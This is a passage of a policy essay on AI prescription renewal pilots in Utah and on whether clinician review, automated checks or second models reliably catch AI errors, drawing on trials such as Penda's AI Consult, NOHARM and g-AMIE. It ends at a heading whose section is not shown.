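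Phase two is more informative because patients receive what the AI decides, but someone has to find out what happens to them. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", and a patient who starts bleeding may go to a hospital where nobody has heard of Doctronic. A month without reports could therefore mean either that no patient was harmed or that nobody connected the harm to the renewal.

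The amended rule requires more checks in total. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, so if the groups follow these classes, physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reached phase two. If none led to serious harm and the risk were the same for every class, the upper limit on that risk would fall to about 0.13%. But antihistamines and blood thinners don't carry the same risk, and the limit for each class alone is still 1.2%.

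Monthly sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If ten of 10,000 renewals are dangerous, a 5% sample has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and a 10% sample has about a 35% chance. Sampling is better at showing that a common kind of error has become more frequent, for example after a software update.

Supporters of staged review can fairly reply that nobody asks a resident to prove a rate of serious error below one in 10,000 before practising alone. The early stages are meant to expose common faults, and they are large enough to do so. If one renewal in 100 had a fault that physicians could recognise, reviewing 250 cases would give a 92% chance of seeing at least one, and a fault in one in 20 would almost certainly appear. That may be all the reassurance a service needs for an acne cream or a hay fever tablet.

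Utah sets the same threshold of 250 renewals for each of Doctronic's medication groups. That isn't enough for apixaban, because a fault in one renewal in 500 could easily go unnoticed in phase one and still cause serious bleeding once thousands of patients use the service. If the length of each stage depended on how much harm a drug can do, as the office's own principle about severe and irreversible harm suggests, blood thinners would stay in the early phases much longer than hay fever tablets, and perhaps would never leave them.

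### Who answers when physicians stop checking

The day after the Utah Medical Board called for the pilot's suspension, the state refused. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still approved every renewal. They said medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and prompted many changes, and that the state could alter or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. They added that the Board is advisory, that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter, and that such letters should come out of public meetings.

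This was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, provided the physicians' review worked. It was a weaker answer to the Board's main worry, renewals without a physician. The state could only promise that the AI would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety", and it gave no figure. The Board's chair, Alan Smith, also objected to how the state had handled the launch. In the Associated Press story *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (ABC News, 2026), he said officials had in effect told the Board it had no say. The state and the Board have since formed a working group, and the state has asked the Board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

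Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group. In a commentary that TechTarget summarises, she argued that the contract does not make clear how far Doctronic is accountable if a prescribing error injures a patient. The state replies that patients keep every right to sue, that each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and that companies must insure themselves against AI-related claims or set aside their own funds. Doctronic's original agreement preserves the right to sue but has no insurance clause. The state's slides list later updates to the terms and conditions "to clarify liability".

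Naming a physician on the prescription provides less accountability than it seems to. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as that physician does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". It may still be fair to the physician, who in phase three will not have read most of the renewals. But as review is eased, the named physician's role in the decision shrinks to setting the protocol.

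Mello also warned of scope creep, where a vendor wins acceptance for one version of a tool and then changes it substantially under less scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add diabetes drugs and others that it left out for safety reasons, and Oskowitz has spoken of letting the AI order and interpret tests. The state has some control over such expansion because the agreement lets Doctronic renew only listed drugs and requires officials to approve changes to its proposal in writing. The state has less control over changes to the AI itself, because Doctronic promises in its proposal to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and the agreement doesn't require an updated system to return to phase one.

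### Should software need a licence?

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He told the Associated Press that he objects to the lack of rigorous standards rather than to AI prescribing itself. Human doctors spend years in training and testing before they practise, and he sees no equally rigorous standards for AI. TechTarget summarises an article in which he calls for a common set of standards for judging when an AI is ready.

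In Utah's pilots, one company needs 95% agreement, another needs 98% and then 99%, and a third has no published pass mark. A licence would let a regulator apply one standard to every company that wanted to renew prescriptions for the same drug. It could also require a demanding examination before the AI is used with patients, as medical schools do for students, so that the early stages were no longer the first serious test. Utah is considering a similar licensing route, described in State of Utah slides, in which the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce standards afterwards. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

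An AI differs from a resident in some ways that a licence would have to cover. A resident who has passed years of examinations and handles 250 varied cases well has usually shown a general competence that carries over to the next unfamiliar patient. An AI can do well on 250 routine renewals and fail on an unusual one in a way that no doctor would. A fault in an AI can also affect every patient with similar records on the same day, whereas a resident's bad habit affects only that resident's patients. A major software update can change an AI overnight, roughly as if a different doctor had taken over. A licence for software would therefore have to apply to a particular version and specify which changes require a new test.

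The federal government could also demand such a test, since the FDA regulates medical devices, including some software. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. They regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before launch. Utah accepts that its agreements do not change federal law. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

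If the FDA does not get involved, the evidence it might have required before launch has to come from the state's own vetting and from the first patients. Utah now intends to send new proposals to third-party evaluators for clinical and technical checks, so some of that testing would happen before any patients are involved.

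## The case for relying less on clinician approval

Utah's plan to send new proposals to outside evaluators shifts some of the safety work away from the physician who approves each renewal. Some critics would shift much more of it, because they see approval by an individual clinician as a weak safeguard that is popular because it is easy to add. They would put the effort into testing, restricting and monitoring the AI instead.

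The law professor W. Nicholson Price II has developed this argument furthest. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that doctors are poorly prepared to be the "human in the loop", a person who takes part in a decision that software would otherwise make alone. He argues that policymakers should stop treating doctors as the final safeguard, and he expects some AI systems to work eventually without constant clinician oversight. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) call clinician-in-the-loop oversight a flawed solution that cannot serve as a failsafe for patients. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, also warn against relying too heavily on human vigilance, but they propose design changes to make it more effective.

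### Why careful reviewers miss errors

People get worse at watching for things that seldom happen. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls this vigilance decrement, where clinicians may relax because an AI rarely errs and then miss the few errors it does make. A physician who reviews 40 renewals a day, from an AI that makes one dangerous mistake in 2,000, will see a dangerous plan about once every ten working weeks, and approving everything will be the right decision on all the other days.

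A better AI can therefore make its reviewer less useful. In the earlier example, the reviewer catches 15 of the 20 wrong plans in every 1,000. Suppose a later version of the AI gets only 5 wrong, but the reviewer now checks less carefully and catches a quarter of those, or about one. Patients are slightly safer, since about four errors reach them instead of five, but the reviewer adds very little, and spoiling even 0.2% of the right plans, or about two, would outweigh the one error caught. These numbers are invented, and trials of automation bias are needed to measure how far real catch rates fall.

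Many clinicians also lack the time to double-check AI, Price told Michigan Law, and many trained before anyone taught doctors to look for algorithmic errors. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that assistive AI can impose "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians".

More time would not help doctors find faults that are invisible in a single case. Price describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray and one result could not have discovered that. Nor could a doctor tell from one case that an AI is slightly less accurate for one ethnic group, since the difference might appear only after somebody compared hundreds of patients.

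Sometimes no suitable reviewer is available. If a tool can do part of an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer, Price says, "you just lost the value of the tool". This objection is harder for defenders of approval to answer than the complaint about time. A hospital can give its reviewers more training and smaller queues, as Tambone and colleagues recommend, but those measures don't help a town without an eye specialist.

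### Who carries the blame

Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary and potentially harmful procedure. If the doctor overrides it, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Agreeing with the AI may therefore be safer for the doctor, even if the doctor believes it is wrong.

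The developer and the hospital have less to lose from this arrangement. If a plan causes harm, they can say that a clinician approved it. The California bill that the governor vetoed would have limited that defence. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that approval is shifting responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors in this way. Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises a Lancet viewpoint in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the organisations that design and deploy these tools should carry more of the liability, and that communities should be able to suspend a harmful system.

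This argument is persuasive about incentives, but it does not show that approval fails to protect patients, since a reviewer can be unfairly blamed and still catch errors. The incentives explain why a company or hospital might keep a weak approval step for years without measuring what share of errors it catches.

### Putting the safeguards in the system

Price would keep clinicians in the loop for now but give them narrower jobs. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that the result is accurate, so a hospital should decide which it wants clinicians to do and prepare them for it. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal clinician oversight. An AI that performs well alongside a leading specialist may do worse in a clinic without one,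 which may be where it is needed most.

Testing before launch would also have to happen where the AI will be used. Price explains in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that the same system can perform differently in a hospital with different patients, equipment or routines. Manufacturers publish little that would help a hospital predict the difference. Fewer than a third of the 903 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024 came with separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter came with results by age.

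An AI system that performs well at first can also get worse. When the coronavirus pandemic began in 2020, systems that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, became much less accurate because the patients in hospital had changed. Price wants experts to audit random samples after launch. Stanford Medicine's (2025) summary of a report from a JAMA meeting on AI describes a similar call for tools modelled on the monitoring of medicines already on the market.

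Other safeguards can act before the patient gets the drug. One is a limit on what the AI may propose, like Nolla's fixed list of acne treatments. Another is an automated check that could apply the apixaban label's dosing criteria to every renewal. Combined with the Utah office's proposed requirement for current laboratory values, this check would have stopped the 82-year-old's plan. Such rules would work equally well however many renewals they covered. A clinician would still have to deal with the plans they stopped, and the rules would not catch dangers that their writers had not foreseen.

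Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, provides some evidence for such rules. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees to its electronic records, with reminders for some common conditions. Within 12 months, adherence to guidelines was above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the difference can't all be attributed to the rules. The rules also covered too few conditions, and Penda turned to a language model to check the rest.

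### Kenya: AI checks the clinician

Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual order of approval. A clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship, sees the patient and makes the plan, and the AI checks it. Each time the officer finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the system sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice the officer can choose to open. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but may then leave the plan unchanged.

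This design avoids part of the vigilance problem because the check runs automatically on every visit. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to run it, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The current design also lets the clinical officer examine the patient and think first. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

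Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits, which implies that the raters found a treatment error in roughly 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

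Physician raters found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. A service that released every green plan without further review would therefore have released many that the raters considered wrong. The raters agreed only modestly about what counted as an error, so these rates are approximate.

The benefit also depended on clinicians paying attention. In the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red alert about as often when clinicians could see the alerts as when the system only recorded them, and the reduction in treatment errors was too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached its clinicians, appointed champions in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40%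 for the others. The median visit took about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. One patient died in each group after the tool had generated red alerts. In one case, the clinician had no access to the alerts. In the other, an infant with low oxygen, it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

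*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial designed to measure patient outcomes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated them with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death.

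| Result | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 | 17 |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimated the likely effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. However, expert reviewers found better treatment plans in the AI group.

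Better plans did not produce clearly better outcomes, which is not very surprising. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, which left little room for improvement, and Penda already audited its clinicians' work. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in hospitalisations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, announced that the tool was safe. Agweyu and colleagues also found no sign of harm, but they caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare, severe harm.

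The trial's result also depended heavily on how clinicians responded to the alerts. Experts examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of the AI's responses mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought 716 of these decisions unjustified. Nobody in the trial rewarded clinicians for heeding the tool, so they treated the alerts with the same inattention that critics expect from clinicians who approve AI plans.

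For a service like Doctronic, Penda's results support adding an automated check to a clinician's own plan. They provide little evidence about letting an AI's plan go ahead without a clinician, because in both studies a clinical officer examined every patient and made every decision.

### NOHARM: one model checks another

A second model could check an AI's plan in seconds, at any hour. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First, do NOHARM*, using 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, at least three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, from ordering a blood test to starting a drug. Both recommending a harmful action and omitting an important one counted as errors. An error counted as severe only if all three raters said so.

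In the current version, revised in 2026, AI systems made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have led to such an error in 37%. In the first version, which tested older models, about 77% of severe errors were omissions. Human reviewers find omissions harder to catch than other errors, and a second model may also struggle with them.

In the first version of the study, one model proposed a plan, and one or two others revised it to avoid harm. The five best three-model teams scored 8 percentage points higher on safety than the five best single models, and teams that mixed models from different companies tended to do better. In the revised study, which used stronger models, teams did not always help. The gain depended mostly on having a strong model as the final reviewer. A model that reviewed a different model's work beat one that reviewed its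 own by 2.6 points on a score combining how complete and appropriate the plan was.

That small advantage suggests that different models make partly different mistakes, and that much of the apparent benefit of review may come from having the best model make the final decision. A service that already uses the best available model to write its plans should expect less benefit from adding a weaker one as a checker.

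Other automated checks have given promising results on test cases. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) tested councils of four models on 100 written eye cases, on the theory that structured disagreement would expose mistakes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined cases in which a clinician suggests a dangerous next step and the AI repeats it. This happened less often when a filter kept only the steps that a model recommended consistently. For 10 of 21 models, the filter would have removed every repeated step classed as potentially fatal. However, it cannot catch a mistake that a model makes every time.

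Models used for checking may need more expert help than they appear to. NOHARM's automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but it was matching answers against a list that specialists had already rated. No such list will exist when a patient asks for a renewal. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) also cites an earlier finding that AI judges barely agreed with one another on absolute scores, even though each was consistent with itself.

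None of these tests followed patients. Wu and colleagues warn against treating their harm rates as rates of real clinical events, and their cases were puzzling questions for specialists, unlike most renewals. A model reviewer has improved scores on written cases, but it is unknown whether it prevents bleeds or hospital admissions.

### The reply from defenders of approval

Defenders of approval can object that monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it. Suppose an update to a renewal service introduces a dangerous error into one in every 500 plans. The service releases 2,000 plans a month, and clinicians read 5% of them. Even if they recognise the error every time they see it, they need about 15 months for a 95% chance of finding it. By then, about 60 patients will have received a dangerous plan. Reports from patients and pharmacists might expose the problem sooner,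 but only if someone connects the harm to the AI.

Some of the evidence for keeping clinician approval comes from Price's own work. He writes that when medical AI errs, "it often goes unnoticed", and he calls current oversight of AI safety problems deeply inadequate. Many smaller hospitals lack the staff and expertise to test an AI locally. A hospital that drops approval today would therefore be relying on monitoring that mostly doesn't exist yet. It is also unsettled who is to blame when an AI errs, and the American College of Physicians wants that resolved before physicians reduce their oversight.

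The objection about timing doesn't apply to automated checks, which can stop a plan before release. Defenders of clinician approval argue instead that models trained on similar data may share errors, so one could confidently approve another's mistake. Missing information is a simpler problem. Two models from rival companies would both renew the 82-year-old's apixaban if neither had the creatinine result, whereas a rule requiring the result would stop the plan. The critics have the better argument on known dangers like this one, since a rule doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance, but defenders can reasonably want a reviewer who thinks differently from the AI to look for dangers that no rule covers.

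NOHARM offers some support for that wish. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases, with and without AI help. AI help improved the plans, although physicians left out many of the AI's good recommendations. If they had added all of the AI's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians or the AI did, so the two were evidently missing different things. But the physicians were writing their own plans, and the study did not test whether they would notice the AI's omissions if they only had to approve a finished AI plan.

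## Does one reviewing clinician catch wrong plans?

Whether a single reviewer reduces errors depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as on how well the reviewer works.

Let *q* be the share of the AI's plans that are wrong, *s* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the reviewer's false-correction rate. Wrong plans that the reviewer misses make up *q*(1 − *s*) of the total, and right plans that the reviewer spoils make up (1 − *q*)*f*. If the reviewer puts right every wrong plan they catch, the share of plans still wrong after review is

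*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*f*

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 60% of wrong plans and spoils 2% of right ones. If 5% of the AI's plans are wrong, the reviewer misses errors in 2% of all plans and adds errors to another 1.9%, so review cuts the error rate from 5% to 3.9%. If a better AI gets only 2% of plans wrong, the same reviewer, with the same catch and spoil rates, misses 0.8% and adds almost 2%, so the error rate rises from 2% to about 2.8%. If *q* is the share of the AI's plans that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong plans the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right plans the reviewer spoils, review breaks even when the errors it removes, *qs*, equal the errors it adds, (1 − *q*)*f*. That happens at *q* = *f*/(*s* + *f*), which is about 3.2% for this reviewer.

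If missing a wrong plan does *w* times as much harm as spoiling a right one, the break-even point becomes *f*/(*ws* + *f*). When *w* is 10, the same reviewer does more good than harm as long as more than about 0.3% of plans are wrong. But *w* may not be large even when a drug is dangerous. With apixaban, for example, a stroke after a needless dose cut may be as bad as a bleed after a missed overdose.

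### Overseeing g-AMIE

Google's trial of g-AMIE, described in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, resembles the approval step in a real service, with actors in place of patients. Half of the 60 scenarios involved conditions that UK guidance expects a physician assistant to manage independently, and half involved conditions beyond that. An actor played each patient in three text chats, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Neither g-AMIE nor the clinicians could give advice, and each drafted a note and a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps.

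One of 20 overseeing physicians, who had a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed each draft without knowing who or what had written it. The overseers could edit any part of the draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome. Other physicians, who had the correct answers to each scenario, rated the drafts before and after editing.

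| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review poor or worse | 20% | 35% | 25% |

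The AI and overseer together did best, but the overseer contributed little to that result. Editing improved the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's draft in 4 of the 60 cases, reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43. Yet in half of g-AMIE's cases, the overseers thought there was a clinically significant reason to change the plan section of the note.

Editing had a more mixed effect on the treatment plans themselves. It tended to make g-AMIE's choice of tests worse and its follow-up arrangements better. The overseers were good at removing invented or incorrect details, which they could check against the transcript. They also often added a missing test or a more urgent level of care, but they did not always fill the gaps. In one case that pointed to a stomach ulcer, g-AMIE's plan lacked the name and dose of the acid-reducing drug and a specific test for *H. pylori*, the bacterium behind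 many ulcers. The overseer of that plan added neither, though both appeared in the plans that began with a human draft.

Raters thought the overseer had made an appropriate decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In 43.3% they faulted the way the overseer had edited the message, and in 6.7% they thought there was too little information to send one. (The researchers also write that raters found inappropriate editing "in most cases", which fits the cases with a faulted decision better than it fits all 60.)

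The researchers offer several reasons why the editing looks unhelpful. A draft that starts with a high score has more room to fall than to rise, so some of the decline may be regression towards the mean. Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's wordy notes, for example by cutting the justification for the diagnosis, and raters may have marked the notes down for lacking details that overseers considered clutter. Overseers and raters may also have had different clinics in mind, with different tests available. If these explanations are right, the overseers may have done better than their ratings suggest, but the trial can't show by how much.

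Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation took in an earlier study, though a comparison between separate studies is rough. It took slightly longer than reviewing a human draft, probably because g-AMIE wrote more. Some overseers later described the editing as mentally demanding.

The trial has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Its sixty constructed cases with known answers do not represent an ordinary clinic, and a text chat does not allow a physical examination. The human drafters had to hold back advice they would normally give, so the comparison probably understates their ability. The overseers had no specific training for the task, and several wanted options that the screen did not offer, such as calling the patient. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work. Every arm of the trial had oversight, which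 the researchers do not list as a limit. Ratings before and after editing partly make up for the missing comparison, but they cannot show how much the overseer's decision to send or hold back the message helped.

Physicians in an older trial also benefited little from a capable AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with the model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it. These physicians were writing their own answers, so they mostly missed out on the AI's help rather than making its work worse.

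### Planting errors to see who notices

The g-AMIE trial does not show how often reviewing clinicians caught dangerous drafts, because nobody knew in advance which drafts were dangerous. Other researchers have measured this ability directly by giving clinicians material with known errors.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose an hourly dose of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed recommended doses that the physicians believed came from an AI, but the researchers had written them. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were dangerous. One of the dangerous ones was a large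 increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were infected and leaking.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommended doses if a machine were about to give them. Festor and colleagues also report 92%, which includes cases where physicians asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped those doses, but that would be a second tier of review.

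The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which shows how often a reviewer may interrupt a plan that would have done no harm. Counting every such stop as an error would overstate the harm, because a physician who stops one safe dose can give another. The physicians' own first choices for the same patient varied widely, and the best doses in sepsis are unknown. If every such stop were an error and 5% of plans were dangerous, about 28% of plans would be wrong after review.

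The errors were also unusually easy to spot. The researchers used extreme doses, which they say may have inflated the rate of stopping, and they set no time limit. Every physician had also chosen a dose before seeing the AI's, which made an extreme recommendation easier to notice. In an approval queue, the clinician usually sees the AI's plan first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians who saw an AI's recommendation before forming their own view became more likely to defer to it.

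Eye-tracking suggests that the intensive-care physicians recognised dangerous doses on sight. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the 19 physicians whose glasses had recorded usable data. Their eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in dangerous cases and 704 times in safe ones. They did not look noticeably more at the AI's explanations, although 19 people were too few to rule out a difference. Nor did they return more often to the chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. Recognising dangerous doses on sight would not help with the 82-year-old's apixaban, because the wrong dose looked normal.

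Most reviewers missed less conspicuous errors in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of these, and only one fixed all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the problem, so a single unusually difficult draft does not explain the low catch rate. Afterwards, 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

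This task resembles approving a routine renewal more than the intensive-care experiment did, because the reviewer reads fluent text that is mostly fine and never looks extreme. Even if the physicians had added no errors to the good drafts, about 15% of the 18 messages would still have been wrong after review.

AI models produce faulty drafts even when experimenters don't plant the errors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that Dartmouth researchers presented in July 2026. The study drew on 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared replies from six AI models with replies that clinicians had written. C4TBH reports that the AI drafts frequently introduced errors and often failed to ask relevant follow-up questions.

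Wrong advice can also worsen a clinician's own reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which some physicians could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and others got recommendations with planted mistakes. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, the mistakes were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. Physicians who received the flawed recommendations diagnosed less accurately, even though they were free to ignore the AI. In an older imaging experiment, systematically biased AI models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

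The group has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw a score and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings from three language models from different families. The physicians given this extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

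That result is encouraging, but the trial scored diagnostic reasoning and did not count how many planted errors each physician rejected. It also cannot separate the effect of the general reminder about accuracy from that of the light on each case. The light is an automated check by three models, so some of the improvement may come from their checking rather than from more vigilant physicians. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would encourage the physician to accept it.

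### Seniority and training

In some experiments, senior clinicians resist wrong advice better than less experienced ones, but far from completely. The clearest older example is a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

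*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 experiment, also compared radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower in the more advanced group, but with only 20 residents, the true benefit could be much smaller. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. When a service chooses its reviewers, their ability to verify the plan may matter more than their job title, because even a senior physician can't verify a renewal without the laboratory results.

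In the intensive-care simulation, physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care stopped 79% of the dangerous recommendations and their seniors stopped 83%, a gap that chance could easily explain. Experience adds little when a dose is extreme enough for anyone to notice. The junior physicians wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the seniors. Counting those requests, the juniors stopped or referred 94% of the dangerous recommendations, slightly more than the seniors' 91%. A service could therefore use junior reviewers safely in such cases, but it would need enough senior colleagues to give second opinions on most plans.

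After one of the dangerous recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change each physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, reversed a correct decision and let the dangerous dose go ahead.

There is less evidence on training. Every physician in both of Qazi's trials had received AI training, and the flawed advice still lowered performance in the earlier one. Training therefore does not fully protect physicians from flawed advice, but neither trial had an untrained comparison group, so whether it helped is unknown. The g-AMIE overseers had supervised other clinicians before, yet their edits did not reliably improve the drafts. The researchers expect training in the specific task to help, which is plausible but untested.

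The last column below applies the break-even formula to these catch rates. It still uses the illustrative false-correction rate of 2%, because none of these experiments measured that rate in a way that would transfer to treatment plans.

| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs caught | Review breaks even when this share of plans is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor and colleagues, extreme doses | 33% | 83% | 2.4% |
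| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced readers | 30% | 45.5% | 4.2% |
| Biro and colleagues, draft replies | 22% | 33% | 5.6% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced readers | 30% | 19.8% | 9.2% |

These results make it hard to give a single rate at which clinicians catch errors. A reviewer who spots gross overdoses can be useful even when the AI is fairly accurate, but the same reviewer may introduce errors into well-written messages whose faults are hidden. The experiments may also overestimate how well reviewers do in practice, because errors were common enough to keep them alert.

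### When the patient is real

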